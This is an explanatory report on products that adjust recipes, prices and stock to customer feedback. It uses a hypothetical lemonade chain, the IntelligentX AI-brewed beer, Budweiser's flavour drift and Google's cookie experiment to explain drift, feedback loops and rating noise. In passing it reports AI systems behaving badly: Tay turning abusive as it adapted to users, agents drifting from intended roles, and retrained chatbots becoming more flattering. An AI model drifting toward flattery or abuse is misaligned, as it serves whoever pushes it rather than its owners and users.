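# Products That Adjust Themselves to Sales and Customer Feedback, and How They Drift from What Was Intended

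## How a product adjusts itself

In a self-adjusting product or service, a computer system repeatedly changes the recipe, price, stock or replies as it learns from what customers do or say. Companies have used software to recommend or set prices for decades. Adjusting beer recipes to drinkers' ratings is newer and much rarer. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are also self-adjusting products, because their developers adjust the models' replies based partly on what users approve of.

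In this report, the *aim* of a self-adjusting product is whatever its owner wants it to achieve, whether or not anyone measures it. The *objective* is narrower than the aim. It is a measured quantity, such as average rating or weekly revenue, that the owner has set the system to raise or lower. The *signal* is the recorded data the system learns from (sales, ratings, reviews, clicks, complaints). The *policy* is the rule, learned or written, by which the system chooses its next recipe, price, stock level or reply. *Drift* is a lasting change in what the system does that nobody decided on and that moves it away from the aim.

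### The loop

Every system of this kind goes round the same four steps:

1. Choose a recipe, a price or a stock level.
2. Record the signal that comes back.
3. Update an estimate of how good the possible choices are.
4. Choose again, using the new estimate.

A hypothetical chain of kiosks sells lemonade that initially contains 60 g of sugar per litre. Forty customers rate each batch on a scale of 1 to 10. Demand averages 200 − 20*p* bottles a day at a price of *p* dollars, so the kiosks sell an average of 120 bottles a day at $4 and 100 at $5. The owner does not know this formula, so the system has to work it out from sales.

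The system adjusts the sugar first, trying a batch with 64 g. It has no ratings for that recipe yet, so it starts from the launch recipe's average of 6.8. The forty ratings for the new batch average 7.2, and the system moves its estimate a quarter of the way towards that result: 6.8 + 0.25 × (7.2 − 6.8) = 6.9. Since 6.9 beats 6.8, the next batch also gets 64 g, or perhaps 68 g if the policy is to keep going in a direction that has raised the ratings. Somebody chose the fraction of one quarter; a larger one would make the recipe follow the last forty customers closely, while a smaller one would make it take many batches to react.

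The system adjusts the price through the same loop, but with a different kind of estimate. At $4, the chain sells 120 bottles a day and takes $480. Over a fortnight at $4.50, it averages 110 bottles and $495 a day. A straight line through those two points gives daily sales of 200 − 20*p* bottles at price *p*, which is the true formula in this example. (Real sales scatter around the average, so the estimate would be less exact.) Revenue is then *p*(200 − 20*p*), which peaks at $500 when the price is $5, so the system raises the price to $5. The objective doesn't include whether customers think $5 is fair or whether they will come back next summer, even if the owner's aim does.

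### Trying things out

The price example worked only because the chain tried a second price. If it had always charged $4, its sales of 120 bottles a day would have fit both the true line and the line 160 − 10*p*. Under the second line, the best price would be $8. More sales at $4 would not show which line was right. If the chain chose the wrong line and charged $8, it would sell 40 bottles a day and take in $320.

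*Exploration* means trying options that do not currently look best, in order to learn about them. Kevin Verstrepen, a professor in Leuven whose group built models that predict a beer's flavour from its chemistry, described what happens without it in FoodNavigator's *Will AI revolutionize how brewers create new beers?* (2024). The models often predicted, wrongly, that more of a pleasant aroma compound would always make a beer better. Verstrepen explained that the group had trained them on commercial beers, and hardly any brewery sells a beer with far too much of something, so the data included almost no examples of more making a beer worse.

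The simplest way to explore is an *A/B test*. The chain randomly assigns the 60 g recipe to half its kiosks and a 66 g recipe to the other half, then compares the ratings after a fixed time. Because the assignment is random, a hot week or a rich neighbourhood is as likely to favour one recipe as the other. The drawback is that half the customers get the worse drink until the test ends.

A *bandit algorithm* (after "one-armed bandit", the slot machine) reduces that cost by shifting choices towards options that have performed well during the trial. In a simple version, nine batches out of ten use whichever recipe has the highest average so far, and the tenth uses one picked at random. If 66 g does well, most kiosks will be selling it within weeks. But a bandit can run indefinitely, so there may never be a point when somebody looks at the result and decides, as there usually is at the end of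 an A/B test.

*Bayesian optimisation* suits cases where each trial is slow or expensive. Unlike a simple bandit, which treats 60 g and 61 g as unrelated options, it assumes that similar recipes get similar ratings, so each batch also helps predict the ratings of similar recipes. For every possible recipe, it keeps a predicted rating and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. One common rule adds the two numbers and picks the recipe with the highest total for the next batch. Say the prediction for 60 g is 6.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and for 75 g it is 6.6 with an uncertainty of 0.5. The totals are 6.9 and 7.1, so the next batch has 75 g, even though its predicted rating is slightly lower. If that batch gets poor ratings, both numbers for 75 g fall and the system tries another recipe.

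All of these can update after each result. Many systems instead use *periodic retraining*, in which the operator refits the whole model on recent data at intervals, such as every night or every month, and leaves it fixed in between. Cursor, an AI code editor, has reported retraining about every five hours.

### IntelligentX, a beer that followed its ratings

In 2016 the London company IntelligentX put beer recipes through this loop and sold the results. It was a joint venture between Intelligent Layer, a machine-learning firm founded by Rob McInerney, and 10x, a creative agency led by Hew Leith. According to The Drinks Business' *UK firm uses AI to brew ‘self-improving’ beer*, the company started with four familiar styles (a British golden ale, a bitter, an American pale ale and a porter) and sold them as Golden, Amber, Pale and Black AI for £4.50 each at UBrew, an open brewery in Bermondsey.

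A code on the bottle led drinkers to a bot on Facebook Messenger. The bot asked for ratings out of ten and posed yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, according to a Wired article quoted by Craft Brewing Business. Elite Business Magazine reported that the algorithm also changed its own questions to get better results, so drinkers early and late in the trial may have answered slightly different questions. Smithsonian Magazine's *Give Me a Drink, HAL*, citing Wired's British edition, reported that the recipes changed 11 times over 12 months of trials.

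The company named the algorithm ABI, for Automated Brewing Intelligence. According to the founders, it used the answers to generate instructions for the master brewer's next brew. It combined Bayesian optimisation with *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a program adjusts its policy to increase the numerical reward it receives for good results. McInerney told The Drinks Business that the firm could not make a million beers, so it had to manage the uncertainty in its model and use its limited data efficiently. For exploration, ABI could draw on a bank of "wildcard" ingredients such as fruit. An attendee at a London business breakfast where Leith spoke heard that the wildcards were meant to keep the beer from becoming middle-of-the-road, and that one brew had recently gained grapefruit (*Robots are making our beer and managing our money*, The Digital Transformation People).

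The brewer could veto ABI's recipes. Leith said in BeverageDaily's *'We give the brewer superhuman skills'* (2016) that the brewer had done so many times, and that the software could not produce a good beer from nothing without a human.

In an undated reply on *intelligentx brewing co*, the company's page on Product Hunt, where start-ups present themselves, someone from IntelligentX recalled that early on everyone asked for a stronger beer. The recipe got stronger, and drinkers liked the result less. The person described this as a success because the algorithm did not repeat the mistake. The loop did correct itself, because the company went on to ask how people liked the beer they had drunk; if it had recorded only their requests, it would have kept adding alcohol.

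It is unclear how much data ABI worked with. Leith told BeverageDaily that the company had spent the year brewing "thousands of minimum viable products", which is hard to reconcile with 11 recipe changes unless he was counting small test brews. Bernard Marr, a business consultant, later repeated claims that a ten-question survey had produced more than 100,000 data points and that 80% of customers had followed the link to answer it. If each answer is one data point, that is about 10,000 completed surveys. An 80% response rate would be very high for a code on a bottle.

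Nearly all of this comes from the founders, and often from what looks like a single press release. Digital Trends' *This brewery is using cutting-edge AI to engineer the perfect beer* printed McInerney's remarks about scarce data almost word for word but credited them to Leith. BeverageDaily credits the line about putting all the customers in the same room as the brewer to Leith, while Smithsonian Magazine credits it to McInerney. None of these outlets reported a blind tasting of a late version against the first one, so it is unknown whether the beer improved over 11 changes. Investors on Product Hunt said that it did, but they had a financial interest in the company.

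The most useful criticism came from the beer blog Beervana. Its post *Won't A.I. Beer Inevitably Result in Bud Light?* (2016) argued that breweries already get better feedback than taps on a phone, because customers spend money. Tastes also differ, so a brewer can appeal weakly to a large group or strongly to a small one, and a recipe that follows the average answer will end up as a beer that most people find adequate. Digital Trends did describe ABI's goal as pleasing the largest number of users, but the company's stated ambition was to win a major competition, such as the Champion Beer of Britain, which calls for a different beer. IntelligentX gave a partial answer on Product Hunt, where it said that it wanted a large, changing variety and no single best beer. But it conceded that its partner breweries limited how many products it could make at once, so drinkers with different tastes would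 still have to share a recipe.

The beer did not last. By August 2017 a sponsored feature in The Independent, *Brent Hoberman and his mentee discuss how to build a successful business*, was calling it a pilot project for Intelligent Layer, which was still working out what its first products should be. In late 2019 *IntelligentX*, a student essay from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, described a subscription in which customers paid £29 for ten cans, gave feedback through an app and received revised recipes in the next box. The student doubted that the firm would make money once every new group of customers meant another variety to brew. UBrew had closed for some weeks that June and went into liquidation a few months later, according to the beer writer Des de Moor. Companies House's *Company Overview for INTELLIGENTX PRODUCTS LIMITED (11519514)* records a company that began in August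 2018 and was dissolved on 29 September 2020. Its listed business is software and data processing, not brewing, but it is very probably the same firm, because the name matches and so does the address, which is that of Techstars, a start-up accelerator that had served the beer at its events. It is unclear why the company closed.

### How such systems differ

IntelligentX had a person review the algorithm's output before brewing, which was practical because the recipes changed slowly. *Craft beer by the people, for the people*, a 2018 student essay from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, cites Bloomberg and the Financial Times in reporting that new recipes came out once a month, in batches of 1,000 litres. A brewer can read and taste a dozen recipes a year. A system that reset a price every ten minutes would make 144 changes a day, and nobody is going to approve those one at a time. The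 owner of a fast system can approve the rule and its limits, but after that has to rely on checking results.

Recipes are still among the slowest parts of a product to adjust. Gladman (2025), in *Of bots and bottles*, surveyed AI in brewing for a trade magazine and found that it makes predictions and suggestions while people do the rest. In a current example, also from Leuven, Verstrepen and Michiel Schreurs say that, given enough data, their model can predict with 80% accuracy how their tasting panel, or the users of the website RateBeer, will score a beer. The model only estimates scores, so a person still has to choose the recipe, brew it and collect the real ones. Data is the limiting factor, and money does not easily fix that. Carlsberg, whose laboratory could analyse up to 1,000 samples a day, began a project in 2017 that it hoped would cut development time by up to 30%, but Gladman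 could find no published results. He takes this as a sign that the savings never came, which is plausible, though Carlsberg declined to be interviewed.

Prices can change much faster, but in shops they mostly do not. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, a retail technology company, told the Associated Press that retailers typically update electronic shelf prices on a regular schedule, often weekly, and that changes within the day are "exceedingly rare" in grocery. His remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, along with a survey by the consultancy Simon-Kucher in which 28% of more than 2,200 business leaders reported using AI software for "real-time price optimization". The survey covered 39 industries, so both can be true. In a recent case of price exploration, also reported in the article, Consumer Reports and two other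 organisations found in 2025 that Instacart, a grocery delivery service, was showing shoppers different prices for identical products at the same stores. Instacart said these were tests that assigned shoppers to groups at random, without using their personal data, and ended them. A person may also stay in charge of prices. McDonald's, for example, offers its US franchisees a pricing tool to help them set their own.

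Stock usually falls between the two, since a kiosk or shop can change its order every day or so. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a small example from 2025, a Claude language model chose an office shop's stock and prices and kept notes.

Those notes are one of three places where a product can store what it learns. The lemonade chain stores it in a fitted demand curve, which is two numbers. If the slope moves from 20 to 15, the owner can see the change and ask why. An agent's notes are longer and messier, but anyone can read them. When a developer retrains a language model on users' reactions, the model stores what it learns in its weights, which are billions of numbers. No one can tell from looking at them that the replies have become, say, a little more flattering since last month. To find out, the owner has to ask the old and new models the same questions and compare the answers.

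## What counts as drift and what counts as adaptation

Suppose the lemonade chain's system raises the sugar in the recipe from 60 g to 68 g per litre over a summer. That could be drift, or it could be what the owner installed the system to do. *Adaptation* is a change in the system's behaviour that serves the aim under new conditions. A change counts as *drift* only if it lasts, it leads away from the aim, and nobody decided on it.

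### The parts of the definition

The word "lasting" rules out random variation that cancels out. With only forty ratings per batch, the recipe will vary by chance, and if it goes 60, 62, 59, 61, 58, it still averages 60 g and has not drifted. But chance alone can also cause a lasting change. If every batch starts from the previous one, and chance moves the recipe up or down by 1 g each time with nothing to pull it back, it will on average be about 8 g away from 60 g after 100 batches.

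Drift also requires a change. If the chain's dispensers have always added 3 g too much sugar, that is a fault, but it is not drift unless the excess grows. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents involving AI agents into types of failure. In one, a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot and got a picture of herself with lighter skin and blue eyes. This failure happened in a single exchange, with no sign that the tool had ever behaved better. The paper classifies 56 incidents (8%) as "accumulated behavioral drift", where an agent's behaviour moved away from its intended role, or from what the user wanted, over repeated interactions. The 8% doesn't show how common drift is, because the incidents come from public databases that rely on media reports, and the media are unlikely to cover a lemonade that slowly gets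 sweeter.

Drift has to be a change in the system, unlike *concept drift*, which in the strict sense is a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls this real drift, and uses "virtual drift" for a change in the mix of inputs alone. If a rival opens next door and the same customers now give the same lemonade a 6 instead of a 7, the drift is real. If a school trip fills the queue with teenagers, who rate the lemonade as teenagers always have, it is virtual. Oda's *What Changed?* (2026) argues that real drift calls for retraining, while retraining in response to virtual drift wastes data and can make the model's predicted probabilities less reliable.

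The lemonade is the same in both examples. A system that made no changes in either one would not have drifted. It might serve the aim worse than before, but that would be a failure to adapt.

In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a change came from the world or from the system. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish shifts that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from shifts that a model causes when it is used. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) uses a separate term, "criterion drift", for changes that come from the algorithm's own choices, and notes that they affect learning in the same way as real concept drift. So an owner who sees the system's predictions get worse still does not know which kind of change is responsible.

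"Nobody decided on" is the hardest part to pin down, because the owner did decide to switch the system on. A workable line is that the owner has decided on a change if they chose it knowingly or set a range in advance that covers it. Treating approval of the rule as approval of everything that follows from it would make drift impossible, while requiring the owner to sign off every change would make almost every new batch count as drift. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line for high-risk AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Adaptation that the provider anticipated does not count. Behaviour that emerges gradually is the hardest case, because a provider that cannot detect it cannot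 tell whether the system is still within the bounds of the assessment.

"Nobody" also has to mean nobody entitled to decide. Wang and colleagues class the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an incident of drift. Tay became racist and abusive within sixteen hours of release as it adapted to what users sent it. Some of those users may well have wanted that result, but they were not entitled to decide what the product was for.

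### Why the aim has to be in writing

Judging whether a change leads away from the aim requires a record of the aim, and memory is a poor record. Anheuser-Busch, the maker of Budweiser, began deep-freezing sample beers in the 1980s. Brookston Beer Bulletin's *budweiser admits flavor drifted over the years*, a beer journalist's 2006 post, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on five of the frozen cans, from 1982 to 2003. Tasters could not distinguish beers brewed five years apart, but the 1982 and 2003 beers were clearly different, and the later ones were less bitter. Seven years before the post, one of the company's brewers had told the journalist that the recipe had not changed since 1876.

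The frozen cans are good evidence that the beer changed. They are no evidence of whether it should have, because a can records what the beer was and not what the company wanted it to be. For that, somebody has to write the aim down. For the lemonade, half a page would do:

- **Sugar:** 50 to 70 g per litre.
- **Price:** $3 to $5.50 a bottle, whatever the weather.
- **Whom it is for:** people of all ages near the kiosks, including those who want something less sweet than cola.
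- **Never traded for sales:** a correct sugar figure on the label, and one price for everybody at the same kiosk on the same day.

A computer can check the first two lines. The third is harder to check because the kiosks' sales records do not show who has stopped coming. For the last line, *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on AI agents that keep learning in use, separates what should stay adaptive from constraints that "adaptation may not trade away", and recommends building those constraints into the fixed part of the system. If the lemonade system could weigh label accuracy against revenue, it would accept an inaccurate label for a large enough gain in revenue.

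The reference also needs a date and the name of the person allowed to change it. If the owner raises the sugar limit to 75 g in June, a 73 g recipe in July follows from that decision and is not drift. But if the owner raises the limit every time the recipe reaches it, the reference is useless for detecting drift.

### Four hard cases

If the system raises the sugar to 68 g because the customers named in the reference prefer the sweeter recipe, that is adaptation, even if the owner finds the result cloying. At 72 g the recipe is over the limit, and the owner has to step in. But it is hard to know whether those customers do prefer it. Suppose 40 people rate a batch at 60 g. The 24 who like sweet drinks give it a 7, and the 16 who would like less sugar give it 6.5, so the average is 6.8. At 68 g the 24 give it 7.5 and the 16 give it 4, so the average falls to 6.1 and the system lowers the sugar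 again. However, people who dislike a drink often don't buy the next one. If newcomers who like sweet drinks replace the 16, the average rises to 7.5. By the reference, this is drift, because the chain has lost two-fifths of its original customers even though its ratings went up.

Raising prices on hot days can fail the "lasting" test even though each rise is temporary, because the rule behind the rises is permanent. Suppose demand on a hot day is 240 − 20*p* bottles, where *p* is the price in dollars. At $5 the chain sells 140 bottles and takes $700; at $6 it sells 120 and takes $720. A system that learns this will charge $6 whenever it is hot. That rule fails the test because $6 is above the limit, and keeping to $5.50 would reduce revenue by only $5 a day. A hot-day price of $5.25 would be within the range that the owner set. If the price went up in a heatwave and stayed there, the case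 would be different because the rise itself would last. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) divides an agent's departures from its goal into wrong actions and failures to act, and reports that failures to act are more frequent. Its example is an investment agent that is told to return to a carbon-neutral goal but doesn't sell its polluting stocks.

A series of changes can each win a vote even though their sum would lose one. Imagine three equal groups of customers and three changes to the lemonade:

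| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sugar | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Less lemon | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| A smaller bottle at the same price | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| **All three** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** |

Two of the three groups prefer each change, yet all three end up worse off. A system that counted how many people preferred the new version would miss this, but one that averaged ratings would catch it, since each change lowers the average by a third of a point. Changes can also go unnoticed because each one is too small to taste. In either case, the right comparison is between today's product and the reference, because people can approve each of a hundred changes without approving of the combined result.

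Budweiser may be a real example of drift. Doug Muhleman, then the company's head of brewing, told the Wall Street Journal that it had never set out to make the beer less bitter, and that decades of "listening to consumers" and adjusting for ingredients and weather had added up to "a drift". The journalist at Brookston Beer Bulletin didn't believe him, pointing out that a beer with less malt and fewer hops is also cheaper to make. US brewers used nearly 27% less malt per barrel in 2004 than in 1950, and less than half the hops. However, these figures cover the whole industry, so they don't show why Budweiser changed, and Real Beer's *Meet the hoppier Budweiser* attributes part of the decline in hops to better ways of extracting their flavour. If the company changed the beer to save money, the change was deliberate and therefore not drift. If Muhleman is right, nobody chose the total change,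 but it may still have served the company's aim. August Busch III judged a beer by whether the drinker wanted another, and the company believed that bitterness builds up and makes people tire of the taste. Budweiser clearly drifted only if the aim was to preserve its flavour.

If an owner's only aim was "to sell good lemonade", nobody can say whether 68 g is drift or adaptation. IntelligentX had this problem. Accounts of its aim ranged from winning a major competition to offering an ever-changing variety, and a beer that moved towards the average taste would have failed those aims in different ways. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly finds that testers have no general criterion for telling an agent that reprioritises on new intelligence from one that pursues a misreading of its orders. An owner with a vague aim can write a reference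 today and judge later changes against it. Using it to judge past changes is riskier, because it is tempting to write down an aim that the product already meets.

### The argument that these systems cannot drift

So far the owner's written aim has outranked whatever customers choose. Somebody who trusts the loop could object to that, and the objection is a serious one:

1. The aim is to serve customers.
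2. Purchases and ratings show what serves them.
3. The system moves only towards higher purchases and ratings.
4. Therefore every change it makes is adaptation.

Customers spend their own money and taste the drink themselves, so they are better placed than the owner to know what they like. On this view, an owner who complains of drift is only complaining that customers disagree with the original recipe. The feedback loop can also correct its own mistakes, as IntelligentX's did when drinkers asked for a stronger beer and then liked it less.

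The claim that the aim is to serve customers is false if the owner also wants something else, such as profit, a traditional flavour or an honest label that loses some sales. It is also false if the product is meant for particular people and the system serves whoever happens to be buying. A defender of the claim could reply that serving customers *ought* to be the only aim, but then the argument applies only to owners who agree.

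Purchases and ratings would fail to show what serves customers if people often bought or praised things that served them worse. This could happen because customers can't judge the effects, such as what sugar will do to their health in twenty years, or because the measure stops tracking the aim once the system pursues it (Goodhart's law). *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models mathematically what follows from a wrong target. An agent generates variants of itself, an evaluator keeps the one closest to a target, and the agent then learns towards that target. Loss is the population growth given up through imperfect behaviour. If the agent takes an action with probability *f* when the best probability is *p*, the loss is about (*f* − *p*)² / 2*p*(1 − *p*) for small errors, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. With a wrong target, the loss measured against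 that target shrinks towards zero as fast as it would with the right one, but the true loss settles at a fixed amount above zero. Generating more variants only gets the agent there sooner.

A permanent gap is not necessarily drift. Suppose that 64 g of sugar serves the lemonade chain's aim best, but 72 g gets the highest ratings. Starting from 60 g, the system improves the recipe until it reaches 64 g, then makes it worse until it stops at 72 g, twice as far from the best recipe as when it began. Ratings rise the whole way. If they had peaked at 66 g instead, the system would have finished closer to the best recipe than it started, and the owner would have been right to use it. Another of Lo and Zhao's results partly supports the defender. Where part of the population already behaves in the best way, natural selection lets it outgrow the rest, as rivals with better lemonade would take over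 the trade. But that recovery can be extremely slow when the error is small, and it doesn't help the chain that is losing to those rivals.

The claim that the system moves only towards higher purchases and ratings would be false if the system responded to noise or optimized for something else. The lemonade chain is a counterexample, since raising the price to $5 increased revenue but reduced the number of bottles sold. Someone defending the claim could replace "purchases" with "what customers will pay", but would then have to explain why collecting more money for fewer bottles serves customers.

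Even a system that satisfied all three premises at every step could produce a bad result if its customers changed along the way, since each step would please a slightly different group. Data is needed to tell whether any of this happens often enough to matter, and the answer may differ between recipes, prices and chatbots.

### How a system's choices get back into its data

Purchases and ratings are hardest to trust when the system itself has helped shape them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers on automated decisions and identifies five *feedback loops*, or ways a decision can feed back into the data. Each loop is named after the part of the process that the decision affects.

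| Loop | What the system's choice changes | In the lemonade chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next | People who dislike the sweeter recipe stop buying, so they stop rating it |
| Individual | What people are really like | Regulars come to prefer sweeter drinks |
| Feature | What the records show about people | An app lists a customer as fond of sweet drinks because the kiosk offered nothing else |
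| Machine-learning model | Which results reach the training data | The chain gets ratings for the recipes it brews and none for those it has dropped |
| Outcome | The result itself | The system expects one recipe to win and puts it at the front of the stall, where it sells better |

Several loops can run at once. Individual and feature loops also have an "adversarial" form, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision. There would be no loop if the chain instead took its ratings from a panel that tasted every candidate recipe, regardless of what the kiosks were selling. The chain would still gather more data, but its own choices would not affect that data.

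Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on an imaginary online platform with two groups of users, which recommended an item to anyone whose predicted interest was above 0.5. In the feature loop, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2, and new clicks corrected the error almost completely. In the model loop, the platform got data only on people who received the recommendation. It quickly learned to predict the more interested group's reactions. It took much longer with the other group, and succeeded only because noise in the data occasionally led it to recommend the item to them, which served as exploration. In the outcome loop, recommending the item made a click 20% more likely and withholding it made one 20% less likely. The platform learned to predict the clicks it was influencing, and its estimates of real interest stayed wrong by about 0.2 in each direction.

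The sampling loop had the most drastic effect. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. Those are harsh assumptions, since real customers tolerate more than one disappointment. The less interested group shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and did not recover. The groups had started almost equal, so the loop alone produced the imbalance. The remaining users were more interested in the item than the original ones, so anyone who looked only at their clicks would have concluded that the recommendations were improving.

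## Noise in the signal and measures that miss the aim

Ratings can mislead a system even if its own choices have no effect on who gives them. Every rating mixes what the owner wants to know with two kinds of error:

*S* = *V* + *B* + *e*

*S* is the signal, such as a batch's average rating. *V* is the recipe's value to its intended customers, on the same scale. *B* is bias, the error that stays the same however often the chain repeats the measurement. *e* is chance error, which varies from one measurement to the next and averages zero.

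A system that picks the recipe with the highest *S* tends to pick one with a high *V*, which is why the method works at all. But a high *B* or *e* also raises *S*, so the chosen recipe tends to have above-average *B* and *e* too. If the recipes are nearly equal in value, the choice depends mostly on these errors.

### Picking the luckiest batch

Suppose the lemonade chain mistakenly brews ten batches from one recipe and labels them as ten different recipes. Forty customers rate each batch, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. Each batch's average rating then has a standard error of 2/√40 = 0.32 points, which is about how far it will typically be from the true average, the one that unlimited ratings would give. The highest of the ten averages is expected to be 1.54 standard errors, or 0.49 points, above the true average. One batch will therefore look about half a point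 better than the rest, even though all ten contain the same drink.

In this report's first example, the system moved from 60 g to 64 g of sugar because a batch scored 0.4 points higher. A batch of unchanged lemonade would score that much higher by chance about one time in ten.

Smith and Winkler, in *The optimizer's curse* (2006), showed that the chosen option should be expected to disappoint even when every estimate is unbiased. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the expected disappointment grows with the number of options, from 0.85 standard errors with three equally good options to about two with thirty. It is smaller when the options really differ, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation confirmed, because chance then has less effect on which one is chosen.

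*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that picking the highest score may still be a sound decision, even if the score overstates how good the option is. *Valuing Winners* (2026), by Berman, Zhang and Zhao, separates the quality of the decision from the accuracy of the estimate by measuring *regret*, the value lost by not choosing the truly best option. If the system picks a recipe that scored 7.3 but is really worth 6.9, while another is worth 7.0, the estimate is 0.4 too high but the regret is only 0.1. In the paper's simulations of A/B tests, choosing the highest average kept regret lowest, but no single correction gave the most accurate estimate in every situation.

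Still, the lemonade chain can lose money by believing an inflated estimate. It might switch to a more expensive lemon for a half-point improvement that doesn't exist. It might also record 7.3 as the score to beat, and then reject a recipe worth 7.1 that would have been an improvement.

### How luck moves a recipe

One lucky batch does little harm, but a long run of them can move a recipe away from its starting point, like the 1 g chance steps in the previous section. Choosing the higher-rated batch makes the steps larger. Suppose that at every update the system tries 5 g more sugar and 5 g less, then keeps whichever batch gets the higher rating. If customers can't taste the difference, the direction is random. After eleven updates, the number that IntelligentX reportedly made in a year of trials, the recipe's root-mean-square distance from its starting point, which gives large departures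 extra weight, will be 5 × √11 ≈ 17 g. More than half the time, the recipe will end at 45 g or below or at 75 g or above, outside the 50 to 70 g that the owner wrote down. Nobody looking at the individual updates would see a problem, because the batch kept each time had the higher rating, by an average of 0.36 points.

Customers notice if the lemonade becomes far too sweet, and their low ratings will then correct the recipe. Near the best recipe, though, this correction is weak. If one of the two batches is really better by 0.1 points, the worse one still wins 41% of the time.

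### Shrinking the estimate

The standard remedy is to shrink each recipe's apparent advantage towards zero by multiplying it by

*t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

where *t* is the standard deviation of the recipes' true values and *s* is the standard error of each average. For the lemonade, *s*² is 0.10. If *t* is 0.2, then *t*² is 0.04 and the factor is 0.04/0.14 = 0.29, so an apparent advantage of 0.49 becomes 0.14. If the recipes are all identical, *t* is zero and so is the estimated advantage, as it should be.

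The chain can estimate *t* from its records. If the averages of past recipes have a variance of 0.14, and chance accounts for 0.10, the remaining 0.04 is *t*². This estimate is rough, even after fifty recipes. To measure the chance part directly, the chain can sell one recipe under two batch numbers and see how far apart the ratings are. Software companies call this an A/A test. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes it as the most useful tool for finding faults in Microsoft's experiments. The paper also reports that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, which gives an owner reason to be sceptical of any winner at first.

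Shrinking can change the order of recipes only if some have more ratings than others. A recipe that leads by 0.5 after 40 ratings has an estimated advantage of 0.14. For one that leads by 0.3 after 400 ratings, the factor is 0.8 and the estimated advantage is 0.24, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

There is some evidence that shrinkage works in practice. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues compared estimates for 167 real experiments with paired replications. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12% compared with taking the results at face value. Their own version, which adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, reduced it by 21%. They work at Meta and were testing their own method, but replications are a fair test. Some of the remaining error comes from chance errors in the replications,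 which no method could remove.

### Who answers, and what they have already seen

Shrinking does not correct the bias, *B*. Some bias is harmless because it leaves the order of the recipes unchanged, as when customers rate every recipe one point too generously. Bias becomes a problem when it favours one recipe over another.

Average ratings can mislead when some customers are more likely to respond than others. Suppose a drinks chain tests a chilli lemonade against its plain recipe, which averages 6.8. Half the customers would rate the chilli version 8.5 on average and the other half 4.5, so its true average is 6.5. But if people who love it are twice as likely to fill in the form, its recorded average is (2 × 8.5 + 4.5)/3 = 7.2, and it beats the plain recipe. If people who hate it were more likely to respond, its recorded average would be too low. In general, when people with strong feelings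 respond more often than people who think a drink is fine, a divisive recipe can look much better or worse than it is, while a mild one gets a roughly accurate rating.

Earlier ratings can also influence later ones. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a randomised experiment on a website where users vote comments on news stories up or down. For five months, they gave some new comments a fake up-vote, gave others a fake down-vote and left the rest alone. The next person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up, and those comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but they also prompted other users to correct them, so they had no such lasting effect.

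Taylor explained in his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (2013), that the experiment had to be randomised because comments that start with good ratings may simply be good. He and his co-authors also found evidence that the fake votes changed people's opinions, and little sign that the votes attracted a different type of voter.

There is little basis for applying the 25% figure to lemonade. UPI (2013) reported that the 101,281 comments in the experiment received 308,515 ratings, about three each, so one fake vote was a large part of what the next reader saw. MIT News reported that the effect also depended on the subject, with herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but none on economics, IT or general news. In the same article, Duncan Watts, who had done earlier experiments on social influence, asked whether the positive bias was peculiar to the site studied.

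Even a weaker effect would matter to the chain if its kiosks displayed a batch's average before asking for a rating. If a few customers early in the morning happened to be generous, their ratings could raise the ratings for the rest of the day, and collecting more ratings that day would not average out the bias. The chain could easily prevent this by hiding the average until the customer has answered.

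### Google's cookies

*Bayesian Optimization for a Better Dessert* (2017), by Kochanski, Golovin and colleagues at Google, describes what is probably the best-documented recipe search on real tasters. The team baked 144 trial recipes in search of a better chocolate chip cookie. Vizier, Google's optimisation tool, used Bayesian optimisation to suggest amounts of sugar, salt, butter, chocolate and other ingredients.

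The first 90 trials took place at Google's Pittsburgh office. Volunteers tasted a control cookie first and then rated the others against it, which helped to cancel out the effects of things like the weather. The team asked them not to compare scores. At first the control was a packaged Chips Ahoy, and the experimental cookies regularly beat it. Some of that apparent improvement could have come from freshness rather than the recipe, which is partly why the team later baked a control alongside the others.

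The other 54 trials took place in the cafés at Google's headquarters in California, where much of this care was impractical. There was no control cookie. People picked up a cookie with lunch and could rate it from 1 to 7 on a tablet near the exit. The team got 0.07 responses per cookie served, whereas in Pittsburgh it estimated that at least 80% of those attending had returned a form. The best-rated California batch averaged 5.4, between "very good" and "excellent", but that average comes only from the small group who stopped at the tablet.

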